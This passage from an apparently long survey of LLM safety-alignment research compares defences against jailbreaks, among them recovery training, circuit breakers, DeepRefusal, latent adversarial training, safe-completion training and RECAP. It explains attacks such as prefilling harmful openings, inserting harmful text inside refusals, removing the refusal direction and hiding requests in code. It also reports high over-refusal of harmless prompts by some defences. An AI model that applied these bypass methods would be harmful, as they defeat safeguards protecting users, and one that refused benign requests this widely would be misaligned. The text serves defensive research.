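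*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this weakness with an attack that skips the likely refusals and selects less likely harmful tokens. The attack can extract harmful content from models that have had recovery training. Measuring only how often a model refuses after a prefix would miss this problem.

The paper's remedy, PRESTO, adds a training term that limits the model's attention to harmful prefix tokens. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to weight earlier tokens. PRESTO aims to make the model's whole ranking of next tokens match the ranking in the refusal data, whereas recovery training mainly raises the top few. On three open models, it improved the average score under this attack by a factor of up to 4.7 on StrongREJECT, a scale that rates how useful a harmful response would be. We can't tell from this factor alone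 how much harmful content remained.

### Longer prefixes and harmful text inside a refusal

Recovery training also works less well when the model has to recover at positions it didn't practise. Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B prefixes of 500 tokens, five times the longest in Qi and colleagues' recipe. It refused 47% to 61% of the time on four sets of harmful requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Much of the skill carried over, but the model still failed to refuse about half of the time.

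Lyu and colleagues also varied the position of the harmful text. They cut off an ordinary refusal at a random point, inserted the start of a harmful answer and had the model continue. A model trained to recover only from harmful text at the start of a response often continued the inserted answer.

They then trained the model on such insertions. For each triplet, they inserted the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer at 32 random positions in the refusal, one at a time. They picked the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text relative to refusing again, and trained it to refuse from there. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

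| Training | 50 harmful tokens at the start | 50 inside a refusal | 100 at the start | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from the prompt | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Refusals from harmful prefixes | 9.0% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Refusals from insertions | 11.0% | 3.4% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Insertion training nearly eliminated the model's vulnerability to harmful text inserted inside refusals, with little loss of protection against harmful text at the start of the response. The same held for Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the success rate of 50-token insertions from 17.0% to 2.1%, but 50-token prefixes succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 13.5% after prefix training.

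These results support the researchers' view that depth alone is the wrong goal, with two reservations. Both kinds of training used exactly 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number, which might have generalised better. Insertion training also varied the position of the harmful tokens and picked the worst case, while prefix training did neither, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

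An attacker who can write into the response would normally have no reason to start it with a refusal. Doing so didn't help against the model with ordinary refusal training, but it did help against the model trained to recover from harmful openings. This suggests that the latter had partly learned to react to harm in one particular place.

### Completing the training without refusals

Training can also use the harmful answers as contexts without adding a refusal after them. Bach and colleagues regard shallow alignment as incomplete learning. In their view, safety training moved the model's predictions in the right direction but stopped early at later tokens, so they push those predictions further in the same direction.

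At each position in a harmful answer, their program finds the 100 tokens whose logits have fallen most between the base model and the safety-trained one. It then penalises the squares of those logits in the model being trained:

$$L_{\text{completion}} = \lambda \sum_{v \in M} z_v^2$$

where $M$ is the set of 100 tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A second loss trains the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The teacher therefore exaggerates whatever safety training changed. This second loss uses mathematics problems, which also help to preserve general ability.

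| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general tests barely moved. Bach and colleagues also tried recovery training on Llama-2, which brought the rate down to 0.8%. That is practically the same as the result for their own method, but Llama-2 was the easiest of the four models to protect. A comparison on Qwen2.5 would be more informative, because their method left almost half of the attacks successful there.

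The penalty suppresses harm rather indirectly. Many of the tokens it targets are punctuation and formatting, and penalising a logit's square pulls it towards zero, which raises the logit if it was negative. The model might become safer partly because harmful text becomes awkward to continue. The penalty also seems to have had a more useful effect on Qwen3. Out of 384 prefilled requests, the number of safe responses that discussed whether the request was safe rose from 9 to 196.

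### Reassessing the answer while the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment gets models to recover from a harmful start even when they have had no practice at it. In refusal training, the refusal normally comes right after the marker that opens the model's turn. Zhang and colleagues insert this marker again partway through a response, which recreates the situation in which the model learned to refuse.

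They use it in two ways. In the first, which they call rethinking, the software pauses at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and copies the response so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the copy and continues the original response. In the second, a linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the marker and decides whether to stop. The classifier needs training on examples, but the model itself does not change.

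With 500-token harmful prefixes on Gemma-2-9B, rethinking produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7% of responses. Both did better than recovery training. A much simpler method, which makes the model say whether its previous response was harmful, reached 95% to 99%, so the marker is not the only way to elicit the model's ability to recognise harm. Rethinking also restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with prefixes of the same length.

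The classifier also did well against altered prompts, where recovery training can fail completely. The AutoDAN attack succeeded on 92% of requests to the original Gemma-2-9B and 94% of requests to the recovery-trained version. With the classifier checking every 25 tokens, the average success rate of four prompt attacks fell from over 50% to 2%. An attack counted as a failure if any check stopped it, even if the model had already written some harmful text.

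Zhang and colleagues report almost no over-refusal from the classifier. A later test on newer models found a great deal. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, ran both versions on three models and measured how often each refused XSTest's 250 harmless prompts:

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Classifier | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
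| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

Both versions still blocked most attacks. With 500-token prefixes, attack success rates fell from 83–94% to at most 14.5% with rethinking and 8.9% with the classifier. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and the original researchers might have tuned the classifier better for the new models. Even so, a defence that refuses 40% to 60% of harmless prompts would be hard to deploy.

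J-Anchor measures signals of harmfulness and refusal in the model's internal states before the prefix begins, and strengthens the refusal signal whenever it drops too far. Yang and colleagues found that as a harmful prefix grew, the refusal signal faded to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal weakened but stayed detectable. That would explain why a reminder can work without practice, since the model still detects the harm even when it no longer refuses.

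These defences run in the software around the model, so they suit a company that hosts its own model. They do little for models that people can download, where prefilling is easiest, because whoever runs the model can switch the defences off. Recovery training changes the model's weights, so its effects come with every copy.

### Is recovery training an output penalty?

Recovery training teaches the model to refuse, but it also makes harmful answers less likely. After a harmful prefix, training on a refusal's first word lowers the next harmful token's logit exactly as much as unlikelihood training would, although only recovery training specifies what the model should say instead.

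If an output penalty is any term that lowers the probability of a harmful response, recovery training includes one. Qi and colleagues describe their method similarly, as suppressing harmful content deeper in the response. The direct effect of recovery training is limited to the position where the refusal starts. Yuan and colleagues' extra term acts at every position, so it is closer to a penalty on the whole answer.

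In a stricter sense, an output-level objective scores whatever the model writes. Recovery training doesn't do this, because it uses fixed harmful answers and fixed refusals and never scores the model's own continuation. A model could learn to apologise as expected after a familiar kind of prefix and then resume the harmful answer a few sentences later, and the loss would not penalise it. Reinforcement learning that starts from harmful prefixes could catch this, because a judge would score the complete response.

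## Does it help to penalise internal states instead of text?

Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when the model processes harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed the method as an alternative to refusal training in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argue that many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so a developer who disrupts the states behind the answer doesn't have to anticipate the prompts.

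### How circuit breakers work

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers written by an uncensored model. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for a model that already refuses harmful requests, examples of refusals.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both models on the same text. At each token, write $s$ for the original model's state at a given layer, which is a vector, and $s'$ for the trained model's. On harmful text the loss is

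$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s \cdot s'}{\|s\|\,\|s'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). If $s$ is $(3, 4)$, changing $s'$ to $(4, 3)$ lowers the loss only to 0.96, while changing it to $(-4, 3)$ lowers it to zero. The loss can't fall below zero, so turning $s'$ past a right angle doesn't reduce it further.

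On the retain set, the loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the distance $\|s - s'\|$, so any change counts against the model. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training starts with all the weight on the harm loss, which disrupts harmful states, and ends with the two losses weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and applied the harm loss at layers 10 and 20. Training ran for 150 steps and took 20 minutes on one GPU.

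This loss avoids the two problems that weaken text penalties at later tokens. The training data supply the harmful answer, so the model doesn't have to generate the opening, and the loss doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the next token. For a vector of fixed length, the size of the gradient is proportional to the sine of the angle between $s$ and $s'$. It is strongest just before the angle reaches 90°, where training stops, and zero at the first step, when the two models are identical. Small numerical differences presumably start the training.

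The loss doesn't specify what the model should do instead, because a vector with many dimensions can be at right angles to another in a vast number of ways. The model usually breaks off into gibberish. The researchers also tried pushing the states towards random directions. Using one fixed direction, as an earlier unlearning method does, failed to converge on Llama-3. Using a new direction at each step converged, but attacks then succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the right-angle loss.

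### Harmful answers without their prompts

Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests. If the training text contains such a request followed by a harmful answer, the model's internal states may still reflect refusal, which would make them of little use for learning to disrupt compliance. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed. Without a request to refuse, the model's states should be closer to those it has when an attack has already bypassed its refusals.

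On these examples, circuit breaking is the purest form of output-based training because the model receives only the harmful answer, whereas DPO and NPO penalise a harmful answer to a particular prompt.

When an example had both a request and an answer, the researchers applied the harm loss to both. They also didn't remove requests for Mistral-7B, which had no real refusal training. On Llama-3, adding answers without requests lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. The original model's average was 38.1% on a longer list of ten attacks, so most of the protection probably didn't depend on removing requests.

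### The original results

The main tests used HarmBench requests. HarmBench's own classifier judged the responses, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
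| Altering internal states | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers out of ten, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The protection also worked in a model that uses software tools. When the model was forced to begin by calling a particular tool, which is much like prefilling, the protection reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether reading the internal states, without changing them, was enough. They trained classifiers on the same data and stopped a response as soon as a classifier flagged a token. At about the same rate of over-refusal, the average success rate of five kinds of attack on Llama-3 was 9.0% with a linear classifier, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The classifiers had an easier test, because the attacks weren't optimised against them.

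### Why a later test found ten times as many successes

Zhao and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version with circuit breakers in the study that introduced DOOR. It did very well in their multi-turn test, but did worse on prefilling than any of the methods they trained themselves. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports a third prefilling result, which is even better than the original one.

| Test on Llama-3-8B | Original model | With circuit breakers |
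|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment*: prefilling | 86.8% | 0.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues: prefilling | 54.7% | 33.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues: multi-turn | 52.1% | 21.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GCG | 30.7% | 4.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues: AutoDAN | 19.8% | 0.0% |

The prefilling test that produced the 33.8% must have been difficult for circuit breakers in particular, because the original model resisted it better than it resisted the others.

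The difference in prefixes is one possible explanation for the gap. Zou and colleagues prefilled a stock sentence promising the requested content, and they acknowledge that the opening of an actual answer can work better. Zhao and colleagues used short openings of that kind. But circuit breakers are trained on harmful answers, so more of that text should trigger them more strongly. The prefix could explain the gap only if the first few tokens often contained too little harm to trigger them.

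The training data are a more likely explanation. The released model learned from examples in the style of HarmBench, whereas the prefilling test used SORRY-Bench. The rival methods had trained on other SORRY-Bench requests from the same categories. When the original researchers trained separate models on different categories of harm, protection depended largely on how similar the test was to the training data. The GCG and AutoDAN results fit this explanation, since those requests came from HarmBench and circuit breakers beat every rival.

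That explanation doesn't fit the multi-turn result, because those conversations also started from SORRY-Bench requests. Circuit breakers let through 20 of 94 attacks, and the next best method let through 42. By the last turn, each conversation already contained several replies that had moved towards the harmful goal. A model that reacts to harmful text wherever it occurs might detect this better than a model trained on single requests and refusals. The original paper made no claim about multi-turn attacks. The judge would also count a final reply of gibberish as a failed attack.

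### How should a judge score gibberish?

The judge may also have contributed to the prefilling gap. In the prefilling test, Zhao and colleagues gave it instructions that didn't mention incoherent text. For GCG and AutoDAN, they used instructions adapted from HarmBench, which don't count vague or very short examples of harm. A response that starts with a harmful sentence and then turns into nonsense could therefore count as harmful in the prefilling test but harmless in the others. A model that refused after the same sentence would be rated safer under either set of instructions, so the prefilling instructions would favour refusal training.

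Scoring both sets of responses with one judge would show how much this matters. The difference between judges probably doesn't fully explain the results, because circuit breakers did best under the multi-turn judge, which was stricter still and counted even indirect help as harmful.

Gibberish can also make a defence look better than it is, because attack success rate alone can't distinguish a safe model from a broken one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, trained a model to avoid harmful internal states without the loss that preserves ordinary behaviour. Three kinds of attack then never succeeded, but the model produced only nonsense, and its win rate on ordinary requests was zero.

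For harmless requests the problem is reversed, because a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would count a gibberish reply as an answer. Zou and colleagues allowed for this by also flagging improbable text, and found that refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests containing sensitive words, and counted unrelated replies as refusals. They found that the refusal rate rose from 11.9% to 53.7%.

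*Beyond Surface Alignment* also counted gibberish as refusal, yet it reports a refusal rate of only 16.5% for circuit breakers, compared with 20.0% for recovery training. Half of its 200 test prompts came from XSTest, which is part of the usual retain set for circuit breakers. The risk of a useless reply to an innocent question about a sensitive subject is therefore much higher than 6.2%.

### Steering towards a safe answer

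*Align in Depth* presents DeepAlign, which trains the model's internal states toward a safe and relevant answer instead of a refusal. It starts from the harmful requests and answers used for circuit breakers. The model rewrites each request into a harmless one with similar wording, then answers it to provide the training target.

The researchers then splice the two answers together, so that the text consists of the harmful request, the start of the harmful answer and the rest of the safe one. Let $s_{\text{bad}}$ be the original model's state at some token of this text, and $s_{\text{safe}}$ its state at the matching token when both the request and the answer are harmless. The loss for the trained model's state $s'$ is

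$$L_{\text{detoxify}} = -\cos\left(s',\; s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

which rewards movement away from the harmful state and towards the safe one. It applies to the last few tokens of the harmful part and to the safe continuation, with a separate weight for each. The earlier harmful tokens are left out because the model needs some sign of harm in its context to know that it should change course. A second loss keeps the states on harmless conversations as they were.

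Hiding a request in a programming task tests this method well, because the harmful content may start late in the answer. In one example, the first 187 tokens of the answer contained nothing useful to an attacker. On Llama-3-8B, this attack succeeded 89.8% of the time against the original model, 45.2% against circuit breakers and never against DeepAlign. DeepAlign also refused 10.1% of OR-Bench requests, compared with 11.9% for the original model.

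When Zhang and colleagues replaced the safe answers with refusals, an attack that alters internal states succeeded 63.1% of the time, up from 7.9%, though the code attack still failed every time. They think this is because refusals all depend on much the same internal direction, which an attacker can remove. The internal-state attack succeeded 72.1% of the time when training pushed states away from harm, as circuit breakers do, without specifying where they should go instead.

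Some defences on internal states withstood attacks much better than others. When attackers adapted to the defended model, they succeeded on 81% of requests to Llama-3 with circuit breakers and 6% with DeepAlign. The study didn't test prefilling. DeepAlign's target is also slightly artificial, because the difference between two states may not be a state the model would ever have. About 0.5% of DeepAlign's responses contained nonsense.

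### Learning to refuse with disturbed internal states

Training can also disturb the internal states and teach the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, does this by removing the refusal direction. To find it, the researchers average the model's states on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. With $\hat{r}$ for that direction scaled to length one, they change a state $h$ to

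$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

If the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$, removing it changes a state of $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$. Training selects each layer with 50% probability, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. On average, a quarter of the states lose their refusal component, and the model has to produce a refusal from what remains. The loss still applies to text, and the data include refusals that start 20 to 25 tokens into a harmful answer.

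| Training on Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | GCG | Requests hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| Refusals from the prompt | 82.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Refusals from harmful prefixes | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Random removal, without harmful prefixes | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Random removal, with harmful prefixes | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.6% | 0.0% | 45.7% |
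| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 2.0% | 49.2% |

Harmful prefixes in the training data accounted for almost all of the improvement against prefilling attacks, and removing the refusal direction alone gave none. Randomly removing the direction accounted for most of the improvement against requests hidden in code. Resistance to GCG required both. On Mistral, 73.5% of the code attacks still succeeded after training with the full method.

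Over-refusal rose with the probability of removing the refusal component from a state, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at the usual setting and 49.5% when it was removed from every state. The full method also scored lower on MT-Bench than the original Llama-3 (5.94 vs. 6.89).

Latent adversarial training, in the last row, searches for the most damaging disturbance instead of choosing one at random. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a compact version of the objective. With $\delta$ for a change to the internal states, $r$ for a refusal and $h$ for a harmful answer, it is

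$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \; \left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, \delta) + \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x, \delta)\right]$$

The inner search finds a small, bounded change to the model's internal states that makes the refusal unlikely and the harmful answer likely. With that change in place, the model is trained using two familiar loss terms, one for refusal training and one for gradient ascent on the harmful answer. The method therefore penalises text, although it disturbs the internal states during training. Because the gradient ascent term covers every token of the harmful answer, training affects late positions in the answer even without refusals that start from a harmful prefix.

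An earlier, untargeted version, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), searched for changes to the model's internal states that made the desired answer less likely, without aiming for a particular harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues introduced the targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They found that the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

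Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training, which already penalised harmful answers, reduced the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding adversarial changes to the internal states and the numerical form of the input during training reduced it to 6.8%. This took nine times as much computation, and accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower, since the team estimates that most of the successes its judge reported in some tests were false alarms.

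### Text training changes the internal states too

Developers can change how a model refuses without penalising its internal states. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on refusals, on refusals with reasoning, and with ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of answers. They then copied internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. These components form a "refusal circuit", which is unrelated to circuit breakers.

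The refusal circuit depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama, after training on plain refusals, a single attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusing. After ORPO, the effects were spread over many components. In Gemma, both methods spread refusal fairly evenly. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those of the other two methods.

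ORPO also gave the best protection against a set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. On Llama, the prompts succeeded 21.8% of the time after ORPO, compared with 47.8% after training on plain refusals. On Gemma, the rates were 3.4% and 44.2%. ORPO's over-refusal was lower than that of plain refusal training on all three models, though still above 30%. These differences can't be attributed to the penalty on rejected answers alone, because ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers and so used a different dataset, with 11,179 examples rather than the 20,000 used for the other methods.

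Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method to have three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. None of the methods they studied had all three, and improving one property made another worse. For example, spreading refusal over many components makes it harder to disable but also harder to correct. The study didn't include circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether acting on internal states would ease that conflict.

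## What changes when training scores the finished answer?

With GPT-5, OpenAI stopped rewarding its models for refusing the right prompts and began rewarding them for answers that were both safe and helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls this safe-completion training and presents it as an output-focused alternative to refusal training.

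*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* mainly concerns dual-use requests, whose answers could serve either a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. In one test, o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, received requests for the technical details of setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly different wording made a request for the same information sound more suspicious.

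### A policy, then a reward

Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, and each category has a written policy on what an answer may contain. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives the prompt together with the policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

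OpenAI had used the same procedure for o3, but o3 chose only between complying and refusing. With safe-completion training, a model can also give general guidance that leaves out operational detail. If it refuses, it should explain why and suggest something safer.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy and somewhere in between for a mild one. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

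$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to the fireworks request. The scores below are invented. The last column compares each reward with the average of the four, as many reinforcement-learning methods do.

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Most of the details, with warnings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
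| General guidance and where to find professional standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

General guidance gets the highest reward, and the bare refusal gets no more than the full details. One weakness of multiplying the scores is that a mild breach, like the second answer, can get a higher reward than a safe but useless reply. Training would at first make the second answer more likely, and would make it less likely only once better answers had raised the average reward above 0.40.

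The prompt still matters under this scheme. The test in OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, but if the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give someone else.

### Results for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts

The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but that comparison is less informative about the method because GPT-5 is a more capable model with a different architecture and training data.

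The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and judged whether each response broke the policy. It rated the safe responses from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, and the unsafe ones were rated separately for harmfulness.

| Prompts | Controlled experiment: safety | Controlled experiment: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | Remaining unsafe answers, in both comparisons |
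|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | about the same | slightly higher | higher | fewer of moderate severity, more low or negligible |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher | fewer of moderate severity, more low or negligible |
| Malicious | about the same | more than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | fewer of high severity, more low |

The safety gain in the controlled experiment is on dual-use prompts. Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and one with useful alternatives 3. Safe-completion training teaches the model to write refusals that score higher on this scale.

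On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from a reward that allows a mild breach in a helpful answer. Many extra minor failures would also make a model's harm look milder if only unsafe answers were counted, so the researchers also counted all answers, and the shift towards milder harm remained.

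The clearest figures on severity come from 620 prompts where a detailed answer could help someone cause biological harm. On these, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic judge. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal version's more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe and 85% of o3's.

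### Better judgement or deeper alignment?

In all of these tests, the model wrote its own answer from the first word instead of continuing a harmful prefix. The results therefore show better judgement about what to include when a request is ambiguous, but not how well the model would resist prefilling.

There is some reason to expect safe-completion training to affect later parts of a response than a reward for correct refusals would. Under Young's theorem, a token receives a training signal only if the choice of token can still change the score. The opening of a response almost entirely determines whether the model refuses, so a score based on refusal gives later tokens little signal. If the score instead depends on how much operational detail the answer contains, the fifth paragraph can matter as much as the first sentence.

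The fireworks example can put a number on this. Suppose the model begins to answer 90% of the time and, once it has begun, gives the full details half of the time and general guidance the other half. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. The gradient on the logit for giving details then has a size of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) \approx 0.11$$

Safe-completion training gives the model practice at holding back partway through an answer, but mostly on requests it is allowed to answer in part. The model still learns to open with a refusal when a request is plainly malicious, so harmful continuations rarely come up in training, as with RLHF.

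GPT-5 Thinking also reasons before it answers, and the supervised stage teaches it to use that reasoning to decide what the answer will contain. If that decision determines the score, the tokens of the answer get little training signal. Prefilling both versions from the controlled experiment with harmful openings of different lengths would show which effect is stronger.

### OpenAI's later models

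OpenAI kept the approach for at least its next few models. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes that model's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. By September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a section headed "Safe Completions".

The main measure in that section is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 used nearly the same measure, called "not_unsafe". A bare refusal would pass on either measure, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a model gives the helpful partial answers the training was designed to produce. OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra improved on its predecessors in both safe completion and helpfulness.

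These scores also come from difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. For ordinary traffic, by contrast, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without help from other safeguards. A shallowly aligned model could achieve a similar figure, since users in ordinary conversations seldom push a model past its opening words.

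Astra also resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new robustness training techniques, which it describes separately from safe completions. In its main test of known jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, so Astra's resistance extends beyond the attackers used in training. Astra also improved against other attackers that could adapt over several turns.

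In these jailbreak tests, the attacker writes the prompts and the model writes its own replies, so these tests don't cover prefilling either. OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data and reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be attributed to safe-completion training.

Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. OpenAI has thus combined scoring the output with a judgement about who is asking.

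An outside test gives a reason not to assume that the model will refuse harmful requests on its own. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

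### Scoring answers that start from flawed reasoning

Reinforcement learning can score the finished answer and also use harmful starting points, which safe-completion training lacks. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with RECAP, a method for models that reason before they answer.

They first showed how easily such models follow another model's reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning that a weak model had written about each harmful request, and made stronger models continue from there. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% in a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and from 95.2% to 76.7% in Qwen3-4B.

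RECAP used this weakness in training. Its training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful requests, RECAP inserted up to 500 words of a weakly aligned model's reasoning towards compliance. For half of the harmless ones, it inserted reasoning towards an unnecessary refusal. The model being trained then continued the reasoning and wrote an answer.

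The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. A safety classifier scores the answers to harmful requests, and another model scores whether harmless requests received a proper answer. Training changes only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote itself, so the model never learns to produce the flawed reasoning.

For each prompt the model writes 16 responses, and training compares each reward $R_i$ with the others:

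$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones score 0. If four of the 16 responses are safe, each safe response gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each unsafe one gets −0.58. If only one is safe, it gets 3.87. Dividing by the spread therefore amplifies a rare recovery, which partly makes up for the weak training signal from expected harm when the model is almost sure to continue.

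If all 16 responses to a prompt are equally good or equally bad, the method drops the prompt. This would exclude requests that the model always refuses. Starting the responses from flawed reasoning makes the model fail some of the time, so training can use those requests. A model that almost never recovers from flawed reasoning would first need supervised recovery training.

The table gives the main results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The figures are the share of answers that were safe, except in the last two rows. The two middle columns show results from training on the same prompts without flawed reasoning.

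| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
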